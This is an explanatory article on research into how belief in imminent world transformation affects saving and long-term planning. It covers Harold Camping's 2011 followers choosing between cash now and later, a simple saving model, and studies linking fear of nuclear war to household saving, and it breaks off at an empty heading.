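# What research on end-times belief shows about behavior under expected transformation

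## Why expecting the end might change what people do

Research on end-times belief examines whether people who think the world will soon be transformed still save money, study, vote and protect the environment. Each of these activities takes money, time or effort now and brings benefits later, sometimes decades later, so people who doubt that future will arrive have less reason to do them. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have looked for this effect among followers of religious prophecies, households that feared nuclear war and, more recently, people who expect artificial intelligence to remake the economy. They can study it without settling whether any of the beliefs is true.

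### What counts as expecting the end

End-times belief is the belief that the present world will end or be replaced, whether by God, people or nature. It can involve hope as well as dread, because many believers expect something better to follow. A belief is dated if it specifies the day or year of the end, and undated if it holds only that the end is near.

Much of the research concerns American Christians, and much of it focuses on premillennialism, the teaching that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign of peace, often after a time of worsening disaster. A premillennialist should therefore expect the world to get worse first, while a postmillennialist, who believes Christ will return after the age of peace, should expect it to improve and may hope to help. Ordinary believers may not keep the doctrines apart. Neiheisel and Djupe (2026) argue in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the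 End Times?* that since at least the late 1970s these doctrines have merged in the public mind into a general apocalypticism, a sense that current events seem to be leading up to the end. If they are right, a person's church is at best a rough guide to what that person expects.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some writers use a stricter definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reserves the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so could automate all human labor. Under either definition, someone who expects transformative AI to bring abundance and someone who expects it to bring extinction share little except the belief that the present arrangement will not last.

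### How common the belief is

Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published its most recent figures in December 2022, from an April survey of 10,156 American adults. In that survey, 39% said "we are living in the end times" and 58% said we are not. The share who said we are was 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelicals, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religious affiliation.

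Far fewer people expect the end on a timetable that would affect their own plans. Only 10% of adults told Pew Research Center that Jesus will definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Another 27% believed in the return but were unsure whether they would live to see it, and 19% thought they would not. Half of evangelicals were unsure. The wording of the question matters, because asking about Jesus leaves out people who expect a nuclear or ecological end. Nearly a third of the US sample described in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* expect the world to end in their lifetime from some cause.

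Premillennialism, the view that Jesus will return after conditions reach a low point, accounts for less end-times belief than its prominence in the research might suggest. One in five American adults holds this view, while 3% expect conditions to reach a high point first. Pew found that 39% of adults say they are living in the end times. Aaron Earls, writing for the evangelical polling group Lifeway Research, divides that group into 14% of adults who hold the premillennial view and 25% who do not. So nearly two-thirds of the Americans who say they live in the end times hold some other view of how the end will come, or no particular view.

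In surveys by Neiheisel and Djupe, 33% of respondents in 2021 and 29% in 2023 agreed that "we are currently entering into the prophesied End Times." These totals are somewhat lower than Pew's, but the word "prophesied" makes the question narrower, so the gap does not show that the belief has declined.

### The horizon argument

A time horizon is how far ahead a person expects their choices to matter. The horizon effect is the predicted fall in saving, study or cooperation when people think the future is less likely to arrive. The economist Joel Slemrod argued in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that a greater threat of catastrophe shortens people's time horizons and so makes them less willing to give up consumption today to invest.

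A small model shows how the effect works and how large it could be. Take a person who lives through two periods. She earns 1 now and will earn 0.5 later, perhaps because she will be partly retired. She can save an amount *s* at a zero interest rate, which leaves her 1 − *s* to spend now and 0.5 + *s* to spend later. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so an extra dollar means less to her the more she already has. She is not impatient: her discount factor, the value today of one unit of money or well-being received later, is 1. The only thing that sets the later period apart is that she gives it a probability *p* of arriving. If it never comes, her savings are worth nothing to her. She chooses *s* to maximize

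log(1 − *s*) + *p* log(0.5 + *s*).

Saving a little more costs her 1/(1 − *s*) in satisfaction now and brings an expected *p*/(*s* + 0.5) later. She does best where the two are equal:

1/(1 − *s*) = *p*/(*s* + 0.5), which gives *s* = (*p* − 0.5)/(1 + *p*).

If she is certain the future will come (*p* = 1), she saves 0.25 and spends 0.75 in each period. At *p* = 0.8 she saves about 0.167, so a one-fifth drop in her confidence cuts her saving by a third. At *p* = 0.5 she saves nothing. Below that she would borrow if anyone would lend to her.

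The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, which depends heavily on the incomes in the example. If she expected to earn nothing later, she would save 0.5 at *p* = 1 and about 0.44 at *p* = 0.8, a drop of only a ninth, because she would still need something to live on if old age came.

In the formula, *p* has the same effect as a discount factor. A woman who thinks the world has an 80% chance of surviving will save as much as a woman who is sure it will survive but cares only 80% as much about later years. A researcher therefore cannot tell the two women apart from their bank balances alone.

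Even a small yearly risk can be enough to reduce long-term saving. If the two periods are thirty years apart, a chance of about 0.7% a year that the world ends (*p* = 0.8) cuts retirement saving by a third in this example, and a chance of about 2.3% a year (*p* = 0.5) eliminates it. Risks of that size would hardly affect saving for next summer's holiday, so a belief that the world will end at some unknown time should show up mainly in long-range plans. Someone who expects the end on a specific date, by contrast, has every reason to pay for food and rent until that day but no worldly reason to keep money for afterward.

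The same reasoning applies to schooling, which is an investment in human capital, the skills that raise what a person can earn or do later. Students pay fees and forgo wages for the first few years, then benefit over a working life, so expecting the end sooner reduces the expected benefits more than the costs. Slemrod suggested that fear of nuclear war might reduce such investment as well as saving.

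Cooperation often depends on the future too. Two traders who could cheat each other today may refrain because each wants the other's business next year, and that restraint weakens as next year becomes doubtful. Similarly, voters have less reason to pay higher energy prices now for a cooler climate in 2070 if they doubt the world will last that long. The argument applies less well to voting itself, because an election can change things within months and many people vote out of duty.

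### Why the prediction can fail

People may not act on the beliefs they state. A survey answer commits them to nothing, and someone can agree that these are the end times to express an opinion of the news or loyalty to a church, while planning for retirement as their neighbors do. Stated beliefs are also often too vague to act on. US Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast in 2026 that the end times are coming but might be a few months or thousands of years away, so his statement doesn't imply any particular value of *p*.

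Neiheisel and Djupe quote Vance as adding that "we've got a lot of work to do right now". According to The Irish Times' *JD Vance says he is doing ‘God’s work’* (2026), he accepts that the work may itself lead to the end times. This is reasoning from duty, which the saving model leaves out because only consumption has value in it. A believer who studies, works and keeps promises because God requires it doesn't need to consider how likely an earthly reward is.

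Belief in salvation complicates matters further because people expect their conduct, but not their money, to affect what happens to them after the end. Danielle Levesque (2016), in an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, described five studies in which people who believe in literal immortality were more willing to accept scenarios where the world ends than people who hope to live on only symbolically. Accepting the end more calmly could make a person careless about this world or steadier in it, probably depending on what they think God rewards.

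The model treats *p* as something people cannot change, so it does not cover people who think they can change it. Suppose a person could raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 by campaigning, praying or doing research. She would gain a tenth of the whole value of the future, the same as if she raised it from 0.8 to 0.9. Pessimism therefore weakens the case for saving but not the case for prevention. The case for prevention depends on perceived control, the belief that one's own actions can affect whether or how the end comes.

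The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues also started out thinking it incomplete to assume that anyone who expects the end will simply give up on the future, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

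Finally, people may expect their savings to matter after the transformation. Suppose the woman in the model is sure of surviving but sees an even chance that she will lose her later income, because a disaster or a machine has taken her job. Her saving rises from 0.25 to about 0.42. Economists call this extra saving against a possible loss of income precautionary saving. If she instead expects her later income to double to 1, her saving falls to zero, although she sees no danger. Two people who both expect an upheaval can therefore change their saving in opposite directions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) addresses the AI version of this problem. In the religious version, saving can take the form of supplies. Neiheisel and Djupe report that apocalyptic belief is associated with preparing for disaster and hoarding guns, and stockpiling of this kind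 is saving that doesn't appear in bank records.

### How researchers test it

The main obstacle to testing any of this is confounding, in which a third factor, such as politics, income or church teaching, produces a link between two others. Pew Research Center found end-times belief more common among Americans with lower incomes, among those without college degrees, in the South, and among Republicans. People with low incomes tend to save less, and Republicans tend to oppose climate regulation, regardless of what they believe about the end times. In a raw comparison of believers with everyone else, these differences would look like effects of belief.

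It is hardest to tell from survey correlations whether expecting the end changes what people do. Researchers ask people what they expect and what they do, then use statistics to compare respondents who are alike in age, income and other traits. Russett and Slemrod used this method on telephone interviews from 1990 in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, and adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological traits. Such adjustment can't account for traits that nobody measured. It also doesn't show whether the belief or the behavior came first, because a person with no savings and poor prospects may find the end of the world easier to believe in, or more welcome.

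In an incentivized choice, researchers ask participants to choose between sums of real money, typically a smaller one soon or a larger one later, and pay them what they choose. Participants who pretend to hold a belief can lose money by it, which addresses the worry that people merely profess their beliefs. Confounding is still a problem because researchers did not assign the participants' beliefs. Believers may take the early money because they are short of cash or do not trust a stranger to pay them months later. Using a well-chosen comparison group and asking about several delays both narrow these possibilities.

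Natural experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the expectation itself. An event outside people's control, such as a medical test result, changes how long a future they expect, and researchers compare them with similar people whose outlook did not change. Prior differences in politics or piety then matter much less. But the event can also affect behavior in other ways. Bad medical news can bring bills, pain and time off work, each of which affects saving and study regardless of how long people expect to live.

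Some experiments randomly assign participants to read either a text about the end of the world or a neutral one. The groups then match on average in income, politics, faith and other traits, measured or not, so existing differences between people don't confound the comparison. But a text about the apocalypse may also frighten readers, annoy them or remind them of church, and any of these could change their answers without changing how long they expect the world to last. A few minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for a belief held since childhood, and most of these experiments record what people say they would do rather than what they actually do.

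## Followers of a dated prophecy choose between $5 now and $500 later (2011)

Money that arrives next month should be worth nothing to someone who is sure the world will end this Saturday. In May 2011, four economists tested this with real money on followers of Harold Camping, an 89-year-old radio preacher in Oakland, California (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, *The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

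Camping, a retired civil engineer, led the Christian network Family Radio. He taught that the Rapture, the moment when God takes the saved up to heaven, would come on May 21, 2011. Everyone left behind would suffer five months of earthquakes and chaos until God destroyed all creation on October 21. He calculated the year by dating Noah's flood to 4990 BC and interpreting the seven days' notice God gave Noah as seven thousand years. He had earlier suggested September 1994. Family Radio advertised the 2011 date in more than 40 countries. Augenblick and colleagues put the cost at tens of millions of dollars, while the Los Angeles Times' *Harold Camping is at the heart of a mediapocalypse* put it at $100 million.

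For comparison, the economists chose Seventh-day Adventists because they held much the same beliefs without the date. The Adventist church grew out of the Millerites, an American movement that expected Judgment Day in 1843. Adventists still teach that Christ will return soon, but also that nobody can know when.

On May 8 and 15, the researchers set up a table outside a public hall in Alameda where Camping led a weekly Bible study, and on May 14 they did the same outside an Adventist church in San Francisco. They offered $5 in cash for taking a survey about beliefs and gave $3 to the participant's organization. Twenty-seven people at the Bible study and 29 Adventists took part. The researchers then excluded two people at the Bible study who were only observers, and a mother and daughter because the mother had gone over to discuss the task, which left 23 followers of Camping.

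### How the choice worked

Each participant received a sheet with pictures of 50 balls, marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Anyone who preferred the $5 to all of them circled a box for that choice. A person's cutoff is the smallest amount they circled.

Coin tosses then determined whether each participant's choice would count. The researchers had randomly assigned participants a 50% chance (one toss) or a 6% chance (four heads in a row). If the choice counted, a researcher drew a ball marked with a dollar amount from a bag. Participants who had circled that amount received a check for it dated four weeks ahead, after May 21. Those who hadn't circled it received a $5 check dated that day.

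Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. Participants can't gain by misstating their preferences, because the sheet determines only which amounts they accept, not which ball is drawn. Suppose a woman values $20 in four weeks the same as $5 now. If she circles only amounts of $50 or more and the $30 ball is drawn, she gets $5 now instead of the $30 she would have preferred. If she circles everything from $10 up and the $15 ball is drawn, she must wait four weeks for a payment she values less than $5 now.

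A participant who accepted every amount from $5 up would receive $79 on average if the choice counted. One who insisted on $5 therefore gave up about $74 on average. Accounting for the single coin toss reduces that loss to $37, and with four tosses it is less than $5.

The logic of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method is easier to prove than to explain to a stranger outside a church. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested it with a card that people could exchange for $2, and the method did not recover that value from their answers. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated their results, which suggest that many people mistake the procedure for an auction in which they get the price they name. Anyone who made that mistake in 2011 would probably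 have asked for more than the lowest amount they would accept. Augenblick and colleagues tried to prevent it by taking confused participants through one ball at a time, asking whether they would rather have the amount on that ball in four weeks or $5 today. Nobody circled an amount below $5, which would have been a clear sign of confusion.

### Near-certainty in one group, ordinary patience in the other

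The Adventists' median cutoff was $7 and their mean about $20. Among Camping's followers, the median was $500 and the mean $487. Only one of the 23 had a cutoff below $500, at $200. The mean is $487 only if the other 22 are counted as exactly $500, so anyone who refused even the largest sum had a true cutoff above $500. Confusion about the method may have raised a few of the Adventists' answers, but it is unlikely to have affected one group so much more than the other.

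Augenblick and colleagues convert these cutoffs into beliefs with one equation. Let *v* be a person's cutoff and *p* the probability they give to the world carrying on past May 21. Let δ be their discount factor over four weeks for money they are sure to receive and use. At the cutoff, $5 now and *v* later are equally good:

5 = δ*pv*.

The Adventists supply δ. If they saw no special danger in the next four weeks, their median cutoff implies δ = 5/7, or about 0.71. Suppose Camping's followers were equally patient and differed only in *p*. A cutoff of $500 then gives

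*p* = 5/(0.714 × 500) = 0.014,

so the typical follower put the chance of the Rapture at 98.6% or more. The figure is a lower bound because the sheet stopped at $500. Even the follower who would have waited for $200 comes out at about 96.5%. To make the typical choice with no belief in the prophecy at all, a person would have to value a dollar in four weeks at about one cent.

After the followers had made their choice, the researchers asked them directly about the prophecy, and the vast majority said they were certain of it. The researchers saved this question for last so that people would not feel bound to choose consistently with what they had said, though some participants may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices.

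### Other reasons to take the $5

Here *p* is the chance that the money will arrive and be of use, so it depends on whether the researchers will pay as well as whether the world will end. General distrust of the researchers is an unlikely explanation for the followers' choices, because the Adventists dealt with the same researchers and mostly agreed to wait for a few dollars more. Camping's followers may have been warier of outsiders, but wariness alone would explain their choices only if they were nearly certain that the check was worthless.

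The sample is a more serious problem. About half of those who approached the table declined after reading the consent form. Some refused because the task looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, and the paper infers that the strictest believers stayed away. But people who came to hear Camping in person two weeks before the date were probably more committed than his radio audience. Camping's own producer, Matt Tuter, told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't know how many of the volunteers distributing brochures believed them. The 98.6% figure describes 22 people at a Bible study and can't be extended to everyone who found the prophecy persuasive.

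Some participants may also have refused the larger sums out of loyalty. In KUNC's *Is The End Nigh?* (2011), the NPR reporter Barbara Bradley Hagerty says she asked a dozen followers about their plans for May 22, and all of them called it an offense to God even to consider that the prophecy might fail. Circling $500 payable in June comes close to considering it. In *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, the philosopher Van Leeuwen (2022) distinguishes how confident someone is that a claim is true from how central the claim is to their identity. He expects the second to produce symbolic acts that affirm membership in a group. A follower with private doubts might well give up an average of $37 to avoid an act of disloyalty, particularly just after a Bible study and in the middle of a survey about faith. Because the choices were private, showing off to fellow believers can't explain much, but privacy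 does less to remove the wish to be faithful to God. The experiment shows that these followers acted as if they were certain even though it meant giving up money. That is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it doesn't establish how likely they privately thought the prophecy was to come true.

### Faith as something people choose

The paper's theory also allows people to live by a belief that differs from their private estimate. It starts from Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet because a believer loses little if God does not exist and gains a great deal if he does. A person in the model has a private estimate, π, of the probability that the world will carry on. She can keep that estimate or adopt complete faith in the Rapture, and she must plan her finances by whichever belief she chooses. No belief in between is worth choosing, because only complete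 faith brings the heavenly reward, *r*, if the Rapture comes.

Say she has *m* to spend and saves *a* of it for later. Keeping her estimate is worth

*u*(*m* − *a*) + π*u*(*a*),

where *u* is the satisfaction she gets from what she spends. Complete faith is worth

*u*(*m*) + (1 − π)*r*.

The believer saves nothing and goes without if the world survives. That is the price of her faith.

To see how strongly this can pull people to the extremes, let *m* be 1, let satisfaction be the square root of spending, and let heaven be worth 1, the same as spending everything today. If she keeps her estimate and saves the best amount, her expected satisfaction is √(1 + π²). With complete faith, it is 2 − π. The two are equal when π is 0.75. Someone who privately gives the world a 74% chance of surviving is therefore better off believing completely that it will end, while someone at 76% is better off keeping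 her estimate. Augenblick and colleagues call this a "demand for beliefs", meaning that people adopt a belief for what it brings them, and fewer should do so as it becomes more expensive.

The researchers used the 6% and 50% conditions to test that last prediction. When the choice was more likely to count, believers could expect to lose more money by acting on certainty, so those close to the threshold should have returned to their private estimates and circled some of the larger sums. The researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in either group. The model predicts no difference for the Adventists, who did not hold the belief. The researchers suggest that Camping's followers may all have been far from the threshold, may have needed longer to adjust, or may have been too few to detect a difference.

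The last explanation is hard to dismiss. Splitting twenty-three people between two conditions leaves about a dozen in each. Even if the higher price would have changed the choices of one believer in ten, a group of twelve would include no such person more than a quarter of the time. The study also couldn't detect changes above its $500 ceiling, because a follower whose cutoff fell from $5,000 to $600 would have given the same answers. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering larger sums.

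The followers' certainty is weak evidence that they chose their belief, because a person who simply found Camping's arithmetic convincing would also have refused the $500. One follower, a 33-year-old actuary, Brian Haubert, told NPR, "I've crunched the numbers, and it's going to happen." The authors argue for choice on other grounds: the prophecy was new, most Christian authorities rejected it, and accepting it meant settling contradictions in the Bible in one particular way.

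The conclusion became narrower between the working paper and the journal article, and the narrower version fits the data better. In the 2012 abstract, the results suggest "the existence of a demand for extreme, sincere beliefs". In the abstract of the published version, *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) say only that the members held such beliefs and that changes in price did not affect them. They still model a demand for beliefs but no longer present it as a finding. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured religious beliefs with financial incentives before.

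### Why the Adventists' patience fits their beliefs

On average, the Adventists gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, which most people would consider extraordinarily high. Yet when they chose between money now and more money in four weeks, their choices resembled those of ordinary participants in laboratory studies. This doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to act on their stated beliefs.

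The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. Most of these participants were middle-aged, so suppose they had thirty years to live and thought the end equally likely in any year, provided it had not already come. A 40% chance over thirty years is then about 1.7% a year, or 0.13% in any four weeks. A risk that small should raise a cutoff of $7 by about one cent. An experiment with 29 people and a sheet of 50 balls could not detect that difference, so Adventists who took the 40% seriously would have circled the same amounts as those who ignored it.

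Over thirty years the same belief should matter a great deal. The woman from the horizon argument earns 1 now and will earn 0.5 later, and her satisfaction is the logarithm of what she spends. If she is certain the later period will come, she saves 0.25. If she gives it only a 60% chance, she saves about 0.06, a cut of three-quarters. If she expected to earn nothing later, she would save 0.5 when certain and 0.375 at 60%, a cut of a quarter. Either cut would show up in a pension account, which the experiment did not look at. The 40% chance of the end is also an average, and could combine a few people who were sure with many who thought the end unlikely.

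The $7 also doesn't measure how patient Adventists are in general. Someone who requires $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now would, at the same rate compounded over a year, require about 79 times her money. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments, finds an average discount rate of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. At that rate, $5.11 would have been enough. The other $1.89 probably reflects the bother of keeping a check for a month, or slight doubt about the people who wrote it, more than anything that affects retirement saving.

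### From a $5 check to a pension

Because Camping's followers believed in a specific date, we can also infer how they would value payments further in the future. Every payment due after May 21 depended on the same *p*, whether it was due in June or at age 65. If *p* was about 0.014, a pension was as pointless as the June check, and a follower who planned consistently would have stopped paying into one. An undated belief doesn't support this inference, because the chance that the world is still there shrinks gradually over the years.

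These choices don't establish whether the followers planned their lives consistently with their belief. Turning down a future check is quicker than leaving a job, and the loss is smaller if the prophecy fails. Several participants said they were running down their savings or making similar decisions, but the researchers did not observe this. The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact the participants again, so they never learned what became of those plans.

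The rest of the evidence comes from journalists. Haubert said he no longer thought about retirement accounts and felt "more carefree". Adrienne Martinez, 27, had given up her plan to go to medical school. She and her husband had left their jobs in New York, and according to KUNC they had budgeted to have no money left on May 21, with a two-year-old at home and a second child due in June. LAist relayed a New York Times story about a mother who had stopped working and stopped saving for her three teenagers' college. One teenager said the parents' indifference had taken away the motivation to work out what to do in life. So a parent's belief may also reduce the schooling of children who do not share it.

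The horizon effect predicts these decisions, in both saving and human capital, but the reported cases can't show how common such decisions were. Reporters look for cases like the couple who spent everything, and nobody counted the followers who kept contributing to their pensions in case the prophecy was wrong.

The simple model of saving also leaves out donations. MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (October 2011) reported that some followers gave part of their retirement savings or college funds to pay for billboards and recreational vehicles carrying the Judgment Day message. Kevin Brown, who handed out pamphlets with Haubert, believed that other people's blood would be on his hands if he failed to warn them. Donors who thought as he did had an urgent use for their savings before the date and expected none after it. A researcher could not tell from their bank statements whether they spent the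 money out of duty or to enjoy it while they could.

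## Fear of nuclear war and household saving (1948–1990)

Unlike Camping's followers, who expected the end on a particular Saturday, Americans who feared nuclear war had no date to plan around, and they feared a catastrophe that people would cause and might still avoid. In the 1950s and 1960s, between 40% and 65% of those with an opinion told pollsters they expected a world war within five years. Most Americans thought an enemy would use hydrogen bombs on the United States if war came, and in 1963, 89% put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50-50 or worse. Slemrod (1982) cited these polls in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* to argue that economists had overlooked the fear of nuclear war as a reason for changes in how much Americans save.

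In Slemrod's model, a nuclear war kills a saver's heirs along with the saver, so it removes both the motive to save for old age and the motive to leave money to children. An illness that shortens one life leaves the second motive intact. Slemrod acknowledged that some responses to the threat, such as planning to retire sooner or building bomb shelters, could offset the fall in saving.

### The Doomsday Clock as a measure of fear

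To test the idea over time, Slemrod needed a yearly measure of fear, but pollsters had never asked the same question for long enough to provide one. He instead used the Doomsday Clock, a clock face that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. The editors set the hands closer to midnight when they judge nuclear war more likely. They started at seven minutes to midnight, then moved to three in 1949 after the first Soviet atomic test and to two in 1953 after both superpowers developed the hydrogen bomb. As the Cold War thawed, they moved the hands back as far as twelve minutes, but by January 1981 the clock was at four.

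The Doomsday Clock is a rough guide to what ordinary savers feared. It records the judgment of a few experts, and Slemrod noted that these experts seemed to prefer rare, large moves that could lag behind events. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and its next move was away from midnight.

Slemrod compared the Doomsday Clock with US net private saving, which combines household saving and companies' retained profits, from 1948 to 1979. After he controlled for income, wealth and unemployment, each minute closer to midnight was associated with a saving rate about 0.17 percentage points lower. A move from twelve minutes to two was therefore associated with a drop of about 1.7 points. The saving rate averaged 10.2% over the period, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

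To check whether an effect of that size was believable, he calculated what a two-period saving model would predict. The predictions ranged from about 0.4 to 6 points, depending on how much the thirty-year risk of war had varied and how readily people shift spending between periods. The estimate of 1.7 falls within that range, but so would most other plausible estimates.

The plain Clock also had trouble with the 1970s, when the editors thought war less likely than in the 1950s but Americans saved no more. Slemrod reasoned that a war would by then have been far more destructive, so he built a second measure:

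threat = (17 − minutes to midnight) × Soviet missiles and long-range bombers.

The 17 is an arbitrary setting that represents the absence of threat. This measure fits the data better but implies a very different effect size. The editors moved the Clock from nine minutes in 1979 to four in 1981, which implies a fall in saving of 0.8 points under the first measure and 3.9 points under the second. The Soviet arsenal also grew greatly over these decades, so the second measure could reflect anything else that changed steadily over the same period.

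A larger weakness is that the editors moved the Clock only eight times in the 32 years, so the 32 annual figures amount to about nine periods, and any other difference between those periods could explain the result. Slemrod argued that a more sensitive measure would probably show a stronger effect, which is reasonable if the Clock's coarseness only adds noise. Three of his four measures remained statistically significant when he controlled for the population's age structure, taxes on capital and defense spending, but a five-year average of the Clock did not. The published version added an index of press coverage of nuclear war, which also supported the hypothesis. Slemrod did not consider the evidence conclusive.

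The business cycle is the most obvious rival explanation. Hendershott and Peek (1984), in *Household Saving*, studied US households from 1952 to 1982 and found that saving fell in the 1950s, recovered in the early 1960s and fell again after 1975. These swings roughly match movements in the Clock, but Hendershott and Peek could largely explain the swings with the ratio of wealth to income and the growth of real income. Slemrod's equations also include wealth and two years of income. Hendershott and Peek later tested fear of war and, according to Slemrod, found that it reduced saving under several definitions. Both explanations could hold if economic conditions caused most of the changes in saving and fear had a smaller effect.

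The size of the change in saving to be explained depends on how economists measure saving. Hendershott and Peek (1984) corrected the official household figures for inflation, purchases of durable goods and other items, and found a fall of 7 percentage points between 1975 and the early 1980s. *Aggregate U.S. Private Saving* (Hendershott and Peek, 1989) also counted Social Security contributions as saving. By that measure, the private saving rate in 1983–85 was 5% below its average since 1950, compared with 20% below in the official statistics. Reasonable corrections to the data are larger than one or two percentage points, so an effect of that size is hard to establish.

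### Twenty countries in the early 1980s

Comparing countries avoids the problem that the Doomsday Clock rarely moves. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used surveys in which Gallup's affiliates asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). His index was the share of people with an opinion who put the chance at 50% or more. For 1981–84, it ranged from 18.2% in Greece to 54.5% in the United States.

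These answers probably overstate the beliefs people acted on. An American who saw an even chance of war within ten years and an even chance of surviving it would, by her own estimate, have a 25% chance of dying in a war each decade and a 42% chance of avoiding such a death over thirty years. At those odds, the woman in the simple saving model, who expects half her present income later, would save nothing. Yet the US private saving rate was 9.6%, even though more than half of Americans with an opinion gave war at least an even chance.

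Slemrod compared the index with net private saving in 20 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In the simplest version, countries where the share of people expecting war was ten points higher saved about 2.5 points less (a slope of −0.252, with a standard error of 0.076). The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error. When Slemrod controlled for income growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working, the estimate rose to 4.1 points.

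| Version of the analysis | Change in saving rate per ten more points expecting war | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, larger countries count more | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| With controls, larger countries count more | −4.1 | 0.5 |
| With controls, without the United States | −4.3 | 1.0 |
| With controls, every country counts equally | −2.2 | 2.0 |

The main reason for doubt is in the last row, which weights every country equally. The slope there is −0.219, with a standard error of 0.200. With only 20 countries and seven quantities to estimate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 points less saving to 2.1 points more, so the equally weighted data can't show even the direction of the effect.

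Slemrod gave larger countries more weight because an average over many independent households should contain less random error. That reasoning is fair for errors that arise separately in each household, but tax law, bank regulation and national accounting affect everyone in a country at once, so their influence doesn't average out as population grows. The weighting also lets a few countries dominate, because the United States and Japan had nearly half of the sample's population.

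The raw correlation between fear and saving is just as sensitive to single countries. With no weights or controls, it is about −0.19, so fear accounts for less than 4% of the variation in saving. Leaving out the United States weakens the correlation to −0.07. Leaving out Luxembourg instead, whose saving rate of 34.5% was far above the next highest, strengthens it to −0.37.

Japan's figures show the risk of reading too much into one year's poll. Slemrod opened with Gallup's 1986 figures, in which Japan, a high-saving country, ranked near the bottom for fear of war, at 15%. In the 1981–84 data he analyzed, Japan's index was 38%, the sixth highest of the twenty countries. The difference in how the two figures count people without an opinion is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

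Differences in pension systems could also produce the pattern. Slemrod took his five controls from an earlier study by the economist Martin Feldstein, who had found that all of them helped explain saving in twelve countries. In the newer data, none had a statistically significant effect until Slemrod added fear of war, and then only the share of old people did. Because these controls explain saving so poorly, they can't do much to rule out pensions as a cause. Hendershott and Peek also explain that the official US figures leave contributions to government retirement plans out of personal saving. If other countries' accounts do the same, a country with large state pensions will appear to save less than one whose workers use private funds, regardless of how much either population fears war.

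The estimated effect is also too large to take literally. If ten more people in every hundred come to expect war and only those ten change their behavior, each would have to cut saving by 41% of income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. The average saving rate in the sample was about 15%, so they would have to stop saving and borrow or draw down their wealth heavily. The estimate is easier to believe if a rise in the index reflects growing fear among everyone, including people who still put the chance of war below 50%. Even then, some of the estimated effect probably comes from other differences between countries.

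The published version, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), covers nineteen countries and gives the same 4.1-point estimate. This agreement adds little evidence because the two versions share nearly all their data.

### Asking individuals in 1990

Surveys of individuals can compare people who live under the same pension system and in the same economy. Bruce Russett, a political scientist, and Miles Lackey had already used survey data this way in an unpublished 1985 paper. According to Slemrod, they found no consistent relation between fear of war and national saving in several advanced countries. But in individual data from the US National Election Survey, those who feared war more saved less, at least among people who saved anything. Russett and Lackey considered the individual data the better test. They were probably right, but the two results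 together do not support the large national effects in Slemrod's cross-country study.

Russett and Slemrod then obtained a grant to run their own survey. According to the grant's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, earlier work supported the hypothesis "but not conclusively" and nobody had yet designed a survey to test it. They had people interviewed by telephone in April and October 1990, after fear of war had receded. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even had fallen from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989.

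Russett and Slemrod examined whether people were saving or drawing down their savings, how their saving had changed, and how much they planned to save compared with what they saved at the time. People who thought nuclear war more likely scored lower on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The second and third measures help distinguish the effect of expecting war from lifelong carelessness with money, which could explain low savings but doesn't easily explain a recent change or a plan to save less.

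The sample was only 431 people, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. If 29% of them feared war, as in the 1989 Gallup poll, the share of savers would have to differ by about ten percentage points between those who feared war and those who didn't for a simple comparison to reach significance. Small studies that find a significant relationship therefore tend to exaggerate its size, so the survey is better evidence that fear and saving were related than of how strongly.

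General pessimism might explain the relation between fear of war and saving, depending on the kind of pessimism. People who are pessimistic about their jobs have a reason to save as a precaution, so economic pessimism could hide a horizon effect as easily as create the appearance of one. Fatalism is a more serious alternative explanation, because a person who thinks planning is pointless may both expect war and fail to save, without the first causing the second. Russett and Slemrod's controls for psychological traits reduce this problem, though telephone interviews can measure such traits only roughly.

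Reverse causation is unlikely in the studies that use the Clock, because the *Bulletin*'s editors had no reason to consult the saving rate before setting it. It is more plausible in surveys, where people with no savings may be more inclined to expect a war. Asking about recent changes in saving doesn't rule this out, since someone who has just stopped saving may want a justification. To establish the direction of causation, researchers would have to follow the same people as their fears changed, or find something that changed their fears without affecting their finances.

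### Saving after the fear receded

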